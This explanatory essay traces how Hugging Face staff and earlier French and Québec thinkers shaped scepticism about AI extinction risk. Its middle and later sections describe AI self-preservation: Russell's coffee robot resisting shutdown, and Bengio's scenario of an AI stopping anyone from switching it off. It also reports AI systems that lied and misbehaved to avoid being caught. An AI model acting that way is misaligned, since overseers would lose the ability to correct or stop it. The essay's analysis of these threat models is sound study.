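# Hugging Face ethics researchers and founders in French and Québécois debate on AI extinction risk

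## The people, the company and how influence can be judged

Hugging Face is a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models. Several people who have worked there take part in the French-language public debate in France and Québec about whether AI could one day kill everyone. They include the philosopher Giada Pistilli, the climate researcher Sasha Luccioni and the company's three founders, and their statements have mostly supported the sceptics. Scepticism was already common in both places, so their influence is hard to judge. They may have introduced sceptical claims to new audiences, or they may have put one more respected name behind claims that were already well known.

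Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, three French entrepreneurs living in New York, started Hugging Face in 2016 and named it after an emoji, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. They soon released the software behind it, and the company grew into a library of AI models, datasets for training them and small applications that run on them. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, reported more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face made its name with open models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix how a model behaves) anyone may download and run. Downloading is mostly free, and the company makes its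 money from businesses. They pay for expert advice, hardware to run applications on, and a private version of the platform for large teams, according to Florent Daudens, the company's press lead, in Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) names cloud services as the main source of revenue. Revenue has climbed to roughly $150 million a year, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, and the company describes itself as close to profitable.

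Hugging Face is legally American, but Canonne (2026), in *Des entrepreneurs français créent une licorne IA aux Etats-Unis, rachetée par Nvidia*, gives reasons to call it French: its founders studied in France, dozens of its employees work there, and in 2025 it bought Pollen Robotics, a robot maker from Bordeaux. Canonne adds that no large French venture fund had ever invested in it, so its ties to France are through people and hardly at all through capital. French journalists have nonetheless readily called it French. Olivier (2026), in *Nvidia met la main sur Hugging Face*, used the phrase "pépite française" (a French nugget, the usual term for a prized start-up), and Lellouche (2026), in *C'est officiel, Nvidia rachète Hugging Face*, introduced the platform as the work of three Frenchmen. LeMagIT's *Rachat d'Hugging Face* (2026) used "franco-américaine". The French label probably helps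 the company's staff get a hearing, since an editor in Paris can present them as local voices who also know the American industry from inside.

### Pistilli and Luccioni

Giada Pistilli, who is Italian, took a degree in political science at Teramo, in central Italy, and spent an exchange year at Sciences Po in Rennes, according to her résumé. She came to the Sorbonne in 2017 for a master's in ethics and political philosophy. When she proposed a dissertation on the ethics of AI, her professor called it "un non-sujet" (a non-subject), she recalls with a laugh in Gastineau's profile, *Giada Pistilli, vigie de l'IA* (2024). She pursued the topic anyway in a doctorate at the Sorbonne and the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Her dissertation, *For an Ethics of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, deals with chatbots and the people who talk to them. She had only just defended it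 when the profile came out in the March 2024 issue of the magazine *XXI*.

By then Pistilli had been at Hugging Face in Paris since May 2022, where she became principal ethicist. Her job included research and, according to her own biography, responsibility for content moderation, which means deciding what users may keep on the platform. She also coordinated the ethical charter of BigScience, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*. Hugging Face launched this open research project with other groups, and it produced the multilingual language model BLOOM. Pistilli stayed at the company for nearly four years and then joined Mistral AI, a Paris developer of language models.

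Sasha Luccioni works from Montréal. She holds a doctorate in AI and did research at Mila, the Québec AI institute, before moving to Hugging Face, where by 2022 she was measuring AI's environmental impact. According to her website, her first TED talk, on what she regards as the real dangers of AI, had passed a million views by January 2024. The site also mentions her place on TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI in September 2024 and a second TED talk in October 2025. She has since left Hugging Face to co-found Sustainable AI Group, announced in May 2026, which advises companies on the environmental impact of their AI.

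Pistilli and Luccioni both had local ties. Pistilli trained in the Paris philosophy faculty whose members were already writing about technology, and Luccioni came out of the Montréal research community. This complicates any contrast between "the company" and "local voices", but employment offers a workable way to separate them. A statement belongs to Hugging Face's share of the debate if the speaker worked there at the time, and everyone else counts as a local voice. Pistilli's statements from her time at Mistral are therefore not part of Hugging Face's share, even if they closely resemble her earlier ones.

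### What the argument is about

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI systems cause the deaths of all or nearly all humans. "Existential risk" is broader, since it also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control over AI or of humanity's prospects. A sceptic who finds the death of everyone absurd may still think it quite possible that people will hand over decisions they can never take back. If a journalist asks only about "existential risk", the answer could refer to either.

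Present harms are the damage AI already does. The familiar cases are biased decisions about people, copyright infringement and disinformation, but the energy AI consumes and some users' emotional dependence on chatbots also count.

The distraction argument, that talk of extinction risk draws attention and resources away from present harms, connects the two. It needs two premises that people often treat as one. The first is empirical. Attention must be scarce enough, and the two subjects must compete for it closely enough, that an hour of radio about extinction takes attention away from the victims of a biased algorithm. This premise fails if alarm about the far future instead makes legislators readier to regulate AI in general. The second is a value judgement that present harms deserve the attention more, which depends partly on how likely extinction is. A listener who puts that probability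 at one in ten will not think the attention misspent. The argument therefore persuades mainly people who already consider extinction very unlikely, which is one reason to expect it to strengthen existing doubt more than it creates new doubt.

Scepticism in French draws on a wider stock of claims than this. Six themes cover most of it:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, is science fiction.
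- Alarm serves the companies that voice it, because a warning about an all-powerful product also advertises the product.
- Present harms come first, in law, in research money and in the news.
- Too few companies hold power over AI, and openness is the remedy.
- AI's energy use needs restraint.
- Nobody should describe machines as persons, with words that credit software with thoughts, wishes or feelings.

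Two of these take a particular form in France. The worry about concentrated power overlaps with concern for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its digital services without depending on foreign companies. The call for restraint has an official name in French policy, *IA frugale* (frugal AI), which means meeting a need with the least computation, energy and material.

The themes bear on extinction risk in quite different ways. Only the science-fiction claim comes near to denying it. The claim about corporate motives is aimed at the people who raise the alarm, and they could be self-interested and right. Concentrated power and energy use are rival worries, which a person can hold while fearing extinction as well. The objection to describing machines as persons works more indirectly: many popular pictures of catastrophe feature a machine that wants something, and a listener who becomes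 convinced that software wants nothing may drop the whole picture. (That would be too quick. A system can do great damage in pursuit of a badly specified target without wanting anything in the human sense.)

In a 2023 interview, TIME put to Delangue the argument that spreading advanced AI widely is dangerous and that a few big companies are easier to control. Delangue replied that the biggest risk was power and understanding "concentrated in the hands of a few", and that openness creates counterpowers and lets regulators see what they are regulating. He did not say that advanced AI was harmless, but the risk he ranked first is the one his company exists to reduce. Daudens similarly told the Reuters Institute that fighting concentrated power was Hugging Face's core mission. The suspicion that companies benefit from the alarm they raise applies here too, since a platform for open models gains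 when people regard openness as the safe choice. Having a commercial interest doesn't make Delangue or the companies warning about AI wrong.

### A test in four parts

Nobody can know how the debate would have gone without Hugging Face, so its influence has to be judged through four narrower questions that can be answered from dated texts.

*Priority* means being the first to state a theme to a French-speaking public. An earlier text in English doesn't count, because that public may never have seen it.

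*Distinctness* is the test of whether the company's people added an argument or a number to the debate. An argument brought over from English counts if nobody had yet made it in French. A measurement meets the test most easily, because it is easier to trace to its author than an opinion about science fiction.

*Reach* concerns who heard the claim, and raw audience counts are a poor guide to it. A million views of a TED talk in English may include very few people in Québec or France, and ten interviews with the same Paris newspapers may reach the same readers ten times. Stronger evidence would be that the claim reached an audience earlier sceptics had not addressed.

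*Uptake* means that journalists, officials or other authors later use a person's words or figures and name that person. In a small example, Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer* (2026) opens by paraphrasing Delangue's warning about an AI industry in the hands of four or five giants, and credits him. This measure misses uncredited borrowing. It also overstates the influence of people whom reporters call because they are easy to reach. At Hugging Face, being easy to reach is company policy. Daudens told the Reuters Institute that researchers there are strongly encouraged to talk about their work and need few approvals to do so.

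Amplification means giving a claim more reach or effect than local voices had already given it, whether or not the speaker made it first. The evidence would show a theme circulating in a narrow circle, then a statement by someone at Hugging Face, then wider use by people who name the speaker, ideally with an argument or number that only the speaker could have supplied. Reinforcement means repeating an established claim, or lending it authority, without measurably extending its reach. In that case, local authors made the claim first, the company's people said roughly the same thing to roughly the same audience, and later writers cite them as one expert among several or not at all. Where the evidence is thin, reinforcement is the safer verdict because it asserts less. The verdict can differ between themes and between France and Québec.

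Two other outcomes fit neither description. Hugging Face's researchers and founders may have shifted their audience's attention to other issues, such as electricity use or lonely teenagers talking to chatbots, without changing its opinion on extinction. Or they may have weakened scepticism about extinction risk by warning of dangers themselves. A researcher who tells the public not to give free rein to AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing or running code) is conceding that people can lose control of such systems, and some listeners will take that idea further than the researcher intended.

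An invented case shows how dates can help in judging influence. In 2017 a philosopher in Lyon writes in a newspaper that talk of a machine uprising benefits the companies that sell the machines. In 2023 a researcher at Hugging Face makes the same point on national radio. In 2024 a parliamentary report repeats it and cites the researcher.

The 2017 article shows that the claim did not originate with the company, even if only forty people read it. It doesn't show that the researcher had read it, and she may well have reached the idea on her own. In the 2023 broadcast she repeated the claim to a large audience, but this widened its reach only if those listeners had not already heard it from someone else in the intervening six years. The 2024 citation shows that her claim was taken up in parliament. Whether she amplified it depends on what the committee would have written without her. If the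 committee's 2021 report had made the same point and credited the philosopher, then the later report changed only the attribution, and she reinforced a view the committee already held. If the committee had never raised the matter before, and took from her broadcast a figure that nobody else had published, it would be hard to deny that she amplified the claim.

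## What French thinkers and officials had already said

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer science professor at the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie in Paris, argued against the fear of runaway AI in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), published when Hugging Face was still making a chatbot for teenagers. Ganascia, who had studied both engineering and philosophy, attacked the idea of the singularity, the moment when machines supposedly overtake human intelligence and people lose control of what happens next.

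French readers already knew the idea of the singularity. Opinions Libres' *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, a 2015 post on the consultant Olivier Ezratty's blog, explained that believers expected superhuman machines around 2030 to 2040, and that humans might then fail to control them. Ganascia added a sustained refutation, published by Seuil, a major publisher, and the book brought him an audience well beyond computer science. Even *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, an interview in the luxury hotel group La Réserve's magazine, introduced him as the book's author.

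The blurb for *Le mythe de la singularité* on the bookseller Readzis' page mentions the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and calls the whole outlook a "nouveau millénarisme" (a new belief in the approaching end of the world). It thus presents people who long for the singularity and people who dread it as believers in one doctrine. This is partly fair, since both groups expect superhuman machines, but a good argument against the optimists' timetable may not answer the pessimists' worry.

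### Ganascia's case, premise by premise

Ganascia mainly addressed the version that comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he disputed each step of it. In this version, computing power doubles at regular intervals and will continue to do so because the doubling is part of a general law of acceleration. Enough computing power will then produce an intelligence that surpasses human intelligence and pursues its own aims, so humanity should prepare for a future it no longer directs.

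**Computing power will keep doubling.** In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Ganascia objected that this "law" only describes what one industry has managed so far, and that components cannot shrink below the size of atoms. The best reply is that the argument only needs growth to last long enough, not forever. Since the early 2010s, the computation used to train the largest AI systems has grown faster than Moore's rule, because companies buy more chips and design them for the purpose. Budgets have limits too, so this reply supports the premise for some years but doesn't support Kurzweil's claim of endless growth.

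Kurzweil treats the doubling as part of a general law, placing milestones from the origin of life to the computer on a single accelerating curve. Ganascia answered that the choice of milestones is arbitrary and that the history of life is full of accidents that could not be predicted from a curve. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari (2017) made the same complaint in a review of the book, *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers of Artificial*, and found it disconcerting that such forecasts leave out wars, famines and global warming. Ganascia also saw a contradiction in using past regularity to predict a break with all regularity.

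The contradiction Ganascia sees is weaker than it looks, since water heated at a steady rate does suddenly boil. A defender of the singularity can also drop the curve from the argument. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. His argument doesn't depend on a law of history, but it fails if further improvements become too difficult. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis, therefore has a stronger objection to Good than Ganascia does. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each round of improvement may take more work than the one before.

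Ganascia disputed the premise that enough computing power produces intelligence. He argued that speed of calculation and intelligence are different things, and that a faster machine may only make the same mistakes sooner. He was right that no one had shown how to get from one to the other. The reply is that danger depends on what a system can do, whether or not we call it intelligent. If software plans, writes programs and persuades people better than humans can, its lack of some deeper understanding does not make it safe. The premise has also become harder to dismiss since 2017, because language models gained many of their abilities simply by being scaled up. Thorstad's work still gives sceptics a reason to doubt a sudden leap, since exponential growth in hardware has brought only steady gains in performance on many tasks, but it does not establish an upper limit.

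Ganascia's philosophy matters most to the claim that a superior machine will pursue its own aims. Engineers call a device autonomous if it operates without someone steering it, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant reserve the word for a being that makes its own law. A self-driving car is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but it did not choose its destination. Ganascia thought that prophets of the singularity shift from one meaning to the other.

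The strongest reply is that Ganascia's distinction holds but the engineer's sense is enough. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If it plans well enough, it will work out that it can't fetch coffee once it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even though people chose its aim and it has no wish to live. The example doesn't prove that real systems will behave this way, but Ganascia's distinction can't rule it out.

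**Humanity should therefore prepare.** Ganascia accepted that one can imagine the scenario without contradiction, but denied that this makes it plausible. He thought forecasters should give the public evidence as well as a story. Those who take the risk seriously answer that precaution depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of everyone's death would justify a great deal of work. Ganascia's side can respond that, by this reasoning, anyone who invents a large enough catastrophe can demand attention for it. As with the distraction argument, much depends on how likely extinction is, and any estimate of that depends on the earlier premises.

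To explain why people believe in the singularity, Ganascia also compared it with religious promises of another world, a parallel that Ben-Ari found striking. He likened technology leaders who warn about AI while building it to firefighters who start fires. He was thus already claiming in 2017 that alarm serves the companies that voice it. That claim fits some of the people raising the alarm much better than others. Thorstad's list of the singularity hypothesis's defenders includes the philosopher David Chalmers, Bostrom, Good and Russell, who argued for it as scholars and were not selling chatbots.

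### Two sceptics who contradict each other

Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri, titled his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (Artificial intelligence does not exist). He argues that the name, which researchers chose in the 1950s, has misled the public ever since. In his view, software applies rules and statistics to the task its makers gave it and invents nothing outside that task. He says a program needs many thousands of pictures to recognise a cat, while a child needs to see only a couple of cats. He prefers the term "augmented intelligence", by which he means a tool that people use and are responsible for.

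In a comparison that French interviewers liked, Julia said the system that beat the champions at the board game Go drew about 440,000 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20. He used the comparison to show how crude machine intelligence is, but he also brought AI's energy use to the attention of a general French public years before the chatbot boom.

His argument about single tasks is weaker now that one language model can translate, program and answer medical questions. Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher with a popular French YouTube channel, rebutted Julia's Senate testimony at length in the summer of 2025. The scepticism that Hugging Face's staff joined therefore also had well-informed French critics, some with large audiences.

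Yann LeCun, the French pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook and later Meta, was similarly calm, though he started from nearly the opposite belief. In *Apprendre aux machines à penser*, an interview for a French security institute's journal, LeCun (2017) defined AI by what machines can do, such as making decisions. He has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he denies that they will want to take over. In his view, the drive to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals and is not necessarily tied to intelligence. In April 2023, a month after an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he told *Le Monde* that wanting to slow AI research amounted to a new obscurantism.

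LeCun's point about domination is a good answer to the danger shown in films, but a weak one to Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off without any drive to dominate. Newspaper readers who hear that LeCun and Julia both dismiss the danger may take this for a consensus, but their reasons conflict. If Julia is right that machines have no intelligence, LeCun's reassurance about superhuman machines is irrelevant, and if LeCun is right, Julia's main reason for calm is false.

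### Philosophers who fear something else

Other French critics of AI were not reassuring. About a month before Ganascia's book came out, the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier told the weekly *La Vie* that he feared what people would do to themselves, accepting a diminished humanity by letting AI into every part of life (Labroux-Satabin, 2017). He was teaching at the Sorbonne when Pistilli arrived there later that year.

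Éric Sadin, a widely read essayist, goes further in his 2018 book *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, which treats AI as a new authority over human conduct. In a passage that the activist site Ricochets reprints in a brochure, he argues that AI's main function is to state the truth, that everyone assumes it judges reality more reliably than people do, and that its findings then become instructions. He calls this a "pouvoir injonctif" (a power to command) and expects it to erode people's freedom to judge and act, on which law and politics rest. A modest example would be a bank clerk who no longer decides on a loan but only passes on the score.

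Sadin describes a loss of self-government in which nobody dies, but which would count as an existential risk if it became permanent. It would therefore be a mistake to class him as a sceptic because he doesn't predict extinction. He and Ganascia both dislike the Californian story about machines, but they disagree sharply about how much there is to fear.

Anne Alombert, a philosopher of technology, connects this tradition to the dispute over terminology. Her February 2025 essay, *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, begins with the habit of attributing mental powers to devices, in terms such as "machine learning", "conversational agents" and "intelligence". She regards these metaphors as part of Silicon Valley's ideology and finds the same mythology in the 2023 open letter, which warned of digital minds.

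Alombert takes her argument from two older philosophers. In 1958 Gilbert Simondon criticised the myth of the robot as a double of man, which people credit with a soul and a separate existence although they design, build and use it themselves. In 1980 Georges Canguilhem, who had supervised Simondon's thesis, objected to terms such as "conscious machine", "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence". He argued that scientists had legitimately compared the brain to a computer as a model for research, but that advertisers then took over the comparison and it came to hide decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

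Simondon and Canguilhem both made the objection in French long before Hugging Face existed, which settles who came first. Alombert's essay doesn't by itself show that Pistilli repeated her, because it was published almost three years after Pistilli joined the company. Canguilhem also came close to the claim about corporate motives when he accused an industry of gaining from talk that makes its products look like minds.

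Alombert still sees dangers in AI, but she thinks the public debate has framed them badly. She argues that language models automate expression as earlier industry automated gestures, and that people who leave their writing to a model may lose the ability to express themselves. She compares this to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king warns that writing will weaken memory. Models also favour the average over the unusual because they are trained to produce the most probable continuation, and later models then learn from that average text. She also warns of disinformation on an industrial scale, which would leave readers trusting nothing.

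Alombert's claim that such systems produce no novelty is too strong, since a model can write programs and arguments that appear in none of its training texts, but her worry about uniformity still holds in a weaker form. She sees the cause as political, arguing that near-monopolies have shaped the technology around collecting data and automating everything. She contrasts ChatGPT with Wikipedia, where contributors write, contest and certify shared knowledge under open rules. Hugging Face's founders make the same argument for openness, but with an important difference. Alombert wants people to deliberate together over what they publish, and a company can release a model's parameters for download without any such deliberation.

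Anne Alombert has continued to make her argument in *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud* (Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau, 2026), a joint interview with Giraud, an economist, published in a journal of political psychology.

A reader could accept all of Simondon, though, and still worry about Russell's coffee robot.

### Parliament and the Villani report

French officials had adopted the calmer tone by 2017. On 15 March that year, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) submitted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, which called for AI that is controlled, useful and demystified. They wrote it for OPECST, the office through which both chambers of parliament study science and technology. OPECST printed its hearings with the report, and Ganascia was among the experts at the first round table, so his arguments could reach legislators in the year his book appeared.

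The government had meanwhile turned to Cédric Villani, a deputy and Fields Medal-winning mathematician. He presented his interim findings to OPECST on 7 December 2017. The office's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) records that its members also met Rémi Quirion, Québec's chief scientist, that morning. Villani's final report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Giving meaning to AI), followed in March 2018.

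Three of the six themes appear in the report of Villani's government mission. In the chapter on ethics, Villani put present harms first, setting aside speculation about existential threats to concentrate on the algorithms that already affect daily life. He worried that France and Europe were becoming digital colonies of foreign platforms, and proposed opening and sharing data as part of the answer. His call for openness chiefly concerned data, and open models of the kind Hugging Face distributes came later. He also gave a full chapter to ecology and called for AI that consumes less energy.

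The essayist Ariel Kyrou (2018) argued that the Villani report still implicitly draws on science fiction figures such as Frankenstein and the Terminator to make AI desirable, even though its credibility requires some distance from the fantasies of the American tech giants. Officials welcomed attractive stories about AI while rejecting the frightening ones.

The civil service was still using the Villani report in 2025. That year, a competitive examination for senior local-government administrators, CNFPT's *3ème concours d’administrateur territorial* (2025), gave candidates four hours to write a note on AI and regional development. The first document in the file was a set of extracts from the report. Officials could therefore encounter its themes without an American company promoting them.

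### The commission of 2024 and its critics

In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed a commission on AI, co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who headed the board of the École normale supérieure. Its fifteen members included LeCun; Julia; Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; the former digital minister Cédric O; and Gaël Varoquaux, a researcher at the national computing institute Inria known for open software. The others came from industry, law, research, philanthropy and the trade unions. Neither Hugging Face nor any organisation devoted to extinction risk had a seat.

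The French Artificial Intelligence Commission submitted *IA : notre ambition pour la France* in March 2024. The introduction to the English edition, *AI* (2024), opens by saying that AI is not new, since it dates from the 1950s, and that its tools are already everywhere. It still treats generative AI as a major turning point. Overall, the commission concluded that AI justifies neither excessive pessimism nor excessive optimism. It gave economic reasons, expecting neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth.

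Its 25 recommendations deal mostly with training, investment, computing power, data and research. The closest to a safeguard against catastrophe is a proposed world AI organisation that would evaluate and oversee AI systems. The commission put French competitiveness at the centre of its proposals. If it had thought extinction a real possibility, it would presumably have made such a body central and said what that body should be able to forbid. Within two weeks the chairs defended their conclusions before parliament's science office (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024).

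Critics replied with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France*, whose title replaces the commission's "ambition" with "fears". The commission's central verdict, "neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic", is a poor guide to a small chance of an irreversible disaster, because people can't decide how to handle the worst outcome by looking at the middle of the range. It is a sensible attitude to employment, though, where the likely outcomes lie between two extremes and governments can correct course. The commission's membership is also open to objection, since several members worked for companies that develop AI and two had already told the French public that there was little to fear.

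Parliament's later work softened the official position only slightly. In the summary of their late-2024 report on generative AI, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin attribute both excessive hopes and "craintes pas toujours justifiées" (fears not always justified) to AI's strong presence in science fiction, a wording that allows that some fears may be justified. According to OPECST, when the rapporteurs presented the report, they borrowed Marie Curie's maxim that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood. The fears that OPECST recorded in the opening remarks at a hearing in the 2025–26 session were about jobs, the environment and copyright.

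### The best French case for taking extinction seriously

Two organisations have argued the other side in French. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit, does research, teaching and policy work on AI safety. In September 2025 it helped launch an international appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. Pause IA, the French branch of an international campaign, wants to halt development of the most powerful systems until someone can show they are safe.

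Their best argument, which does not rely on Kurzweil, starts from how large models are made. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it has learned. Tests can miss behaviour that only appears in new circumstances. Competing companies have reasons to give such systems more capability and more freedom to act before anyone understands them well. Most of the resulting errors will be correctable, but a system capable enough to evade correction could make one that isn't. Since developers create the risk, they should have to show that it is acceptable before they continue, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do.

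This argument does not depend on a date for the singularity or on a conscious machine, so most of Ganascia's objections do not apply to it. It also weakens the distraction argument, because a duty to test before release would also help the victims of a biased system. It shows that developers cannot exclude a catastrophe, but it does not show that one is likely or estimate the probability. A sceptic may reasonably ask how much progress in medicine or science a pause would hold back. A French pause would not bind American or Chinese companies, which is why both organisations look to international agreement.

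The argument conflicts directly with the case for open models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. People who mainly fear concentrated power will see that as a protection, while those who mainly fear loss of control will see it as the problem.

### Who came first in France

The table gives the earliest clear French statement found for each theme. All six predate Pistilli's arrival at Hugging Face in May 2022. Hugging Face's researchers and founders could still add something on two themes, energy and openness. Villani and Julia discussed AI's energy use without measuring individual models, and Villani's discussion of openness was about data.

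| Theme | Earliest French statement found | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is science fiction | Ganascia, 2017 | A full argument against the singularity |
| Alarm serves the companies that voice it | Ganascia, 2017 | Technology leaders as firefighters who start fires; Canguilhem made a related point about advertising in 1980 |
| Present harms come first | Villani, March 2018 | Everyday algorithms ahead of speculation about existential threats |
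| Power is too concentrated and openness is the remedy | Villani, March 2018 | Dependence on foreign platforms; open and shared data |
| AI's energy use must be restrained | Villani, March 2018 | A call for less energy-hungry AI; Julia's comparison in watts followed in 2019 |
| Machines should not be described as persons | Simondon, 1958 | The robot as a mythical double of man; Canguilhem applied the objection to "artificial intelligence" in 1980 |

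## How Québec's debate differed from France's

French sceptics mostly argued against people in other countries, such as Kurzweil in the United States and Bostrom in Oxford. In Québec, the best-known person raising the alarm is Yoshua Bengio, who teaches at the Université de Montréal and was for years the scientific director of Mila, the institute where Luccioni did research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Québec sceptics therefore have to disagree with the province's most famous AI scientist in front of an audience that probably already knows his views.

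### Bengio's case

Bengio used to be less worried. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Bengio (2018) wrote that AI needed ethical rules because the science was leaving university laboratories and people could exploit it for good or harm. Many researchers then thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and that summer he wrote that human-level AI could arrive within two decades or even a few years.

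He set out his reasons in French in Obvia's *Dialogues interdisciplinaires* (2024), a collection of short texts that followed a panel at Mila on 14 August 2023. He starts from the claim that nothing in neuroscience or computing suggests human intelligence is the highest possible, and that digital machines that matched the human brain would also have advantages over it. He argues that nobody can show that any advanced system is safe from escaping its makers' control. If a system became competent enough and its aims conflicted with ours, people might lose the conflict.

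The simplest catastrophe Bengio describes begins when someone deliberately gives a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself, as some people already say they want to do. The system then does everything it can to stop anyone from switching it off. This scenario requires only one reckless person, whereas Russell's coffee robot depends on a claim about how planning works. That makes Bengio's version easier to believe but also easier to guard against, since governments can restrict who works on such systems. He puts access first among the four factors he thinks governments can influence. The others are misalignment (the gap between what a system does and what its makers intended), raw intellectual power and a system's scope to act in the world.

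Like Ganascia in his book, Bengio rejects the singularity as implausible. Many computational problems remain intractable for any machine with limited computing power, so he thinks every intelligence has a ceiling. But this does little to reassure him about the risk from AI.

Bengio does not claim that disaster is certain. Owen's *AI's existential risks*, from autumn 2024, summarised a podcast interview in which he argued that even a small chance of an existential threat justifies great caution. Bengio also thought people exaggerated his split with LeCun. He said the two men disagreed about the timing and industry's ability to contain the danger, but agreed that it was possible. This is a generous reading of LeCun's public dismissals, and agreeing that the danger is possible doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing it.

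Bengio's tone has sharpened since. In September 2026, he told the news agency AFP in Montréal that humanity was losing control of AI (Boursorama, *On perd le contrôle*, 2026). In the English version, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Days later, the host of *Tout le monde en parle*, a popular Sunday-evening talk show, asked him whether an AI apocalypse was under way. He hesitated before answering "Peut-être" (perhaps), according to Lepage-Boily's *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant* (2026). He spoke of swarms of AI systems that had lied and then misbehaved to avoid being caught, and of AI that could design viruses and persuade people to help spread them. In late November, he also warned Americans in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

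### The agenda before the alarm

Québec had a public programme for AI ethics more than four years before Bengio signed the letter. The Université de Montréal began work on the Montréal Declaration on 3 November 2017 with a draft built around seven values. More than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups then discussed the draft in 15 workshops over three months (Sharing4Good, *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*). *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino, 2018) documents the process in detail. The university unveiled the result on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funder (Mila, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

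By then the seven values had become ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. They are not ranked. The university published them in French as the *Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), so they count when judging who first introduced a theme to a French-speaking public.

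None of the ten principles in Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions extinction. The closest provisions in the English text are that people must always be able to verify that systems do what their makers programmed them to do, and that only humans may decide to kill. The first danger of AI given in the preamble is the illusion that calculation can master the future, which is closer to Sadin's worry than to Bengio's present one.

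The Declaration's prudence principle recommends restricting open access to an algorithm when its misuse would endanger public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". The second condition excludes improbable catastrophes. Bengio supported the Declaration, but he has since departed from it by arguing that a small probability is enough when everyone's life is at stake.

On other subjects, the Declaration makes many of the points that Hugging Face's staff later made to French-speaking audiences. It calls for AI research to stay open to all, and it supports shared algorithms, open data and enough variety among suppliers to prevent monopolies. It also calls for data centres and hardware to aim for the greatest energy efficiency and lower emissions over their whole life cycle, with less electronic waste and less damage from mining. It gives no figures for any of this, but by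 2022 Luccioni was supplying some through her measurements at Hugging Face.

The drafters also opposed systems that imitate a human voice or appearance closely enough to confuse people, and wanted anyone using a chatbot to be able to tell that it was one. These rules are for designers and don't address the way people talk about machines, which troubled Simondon and Canguilhem. The drafters themselves wrote of "intelligent machines" that can keep people company.

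Québec also set up Obvia, a permanent observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society, which brings together more than 260 researchers from 18 colleges and universities. Bengio supported its creation as a co-researcher. He helped build institutions concerned with present harms before he became the main voice on extinction risk, and no one in the French debate had quite the same combination of roles.

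### Critics of the boom

Other Québec scholars were less comfortable with the AI sector and its public funding. In *L'intelligence artificielle au Québec*, Colleret and Gingras (2020), who both worked at the Université du Québec à Montréal, examined the links between the sector's organisations and the promises on which governments had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. They called the sector "un réseau tricoté serré" (a tight-knit network) and concluded that a small number of actors had positioned themselves to control the direction of most publicly funded AI projects. The concentrated power they described was in Montréal and partly in universities, not only in Californian companies.

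By 2021, IRIS, a Québec institute that studies economic and social policy, was asking whether governments were acting responsibly in backing AI without reservation. Official advisers had compared AI's potential to that of hydroelectricity in the 1960s, which transformed Québec's economy. Governments were also paying to attract companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft to Montréal.

Both criticisms were aimed at enthusiasm. The critics suspected that researchers and companies exaggerated what AI would do for the economy in order to win public money. French critics such as Ganascia had a different target, technology leaders who frightened the public. (The Canadian research community was itself divided, as the title of *Sciences et dissonances*, an INRS study of its public discourse from 2012 to 2023, suggests.)

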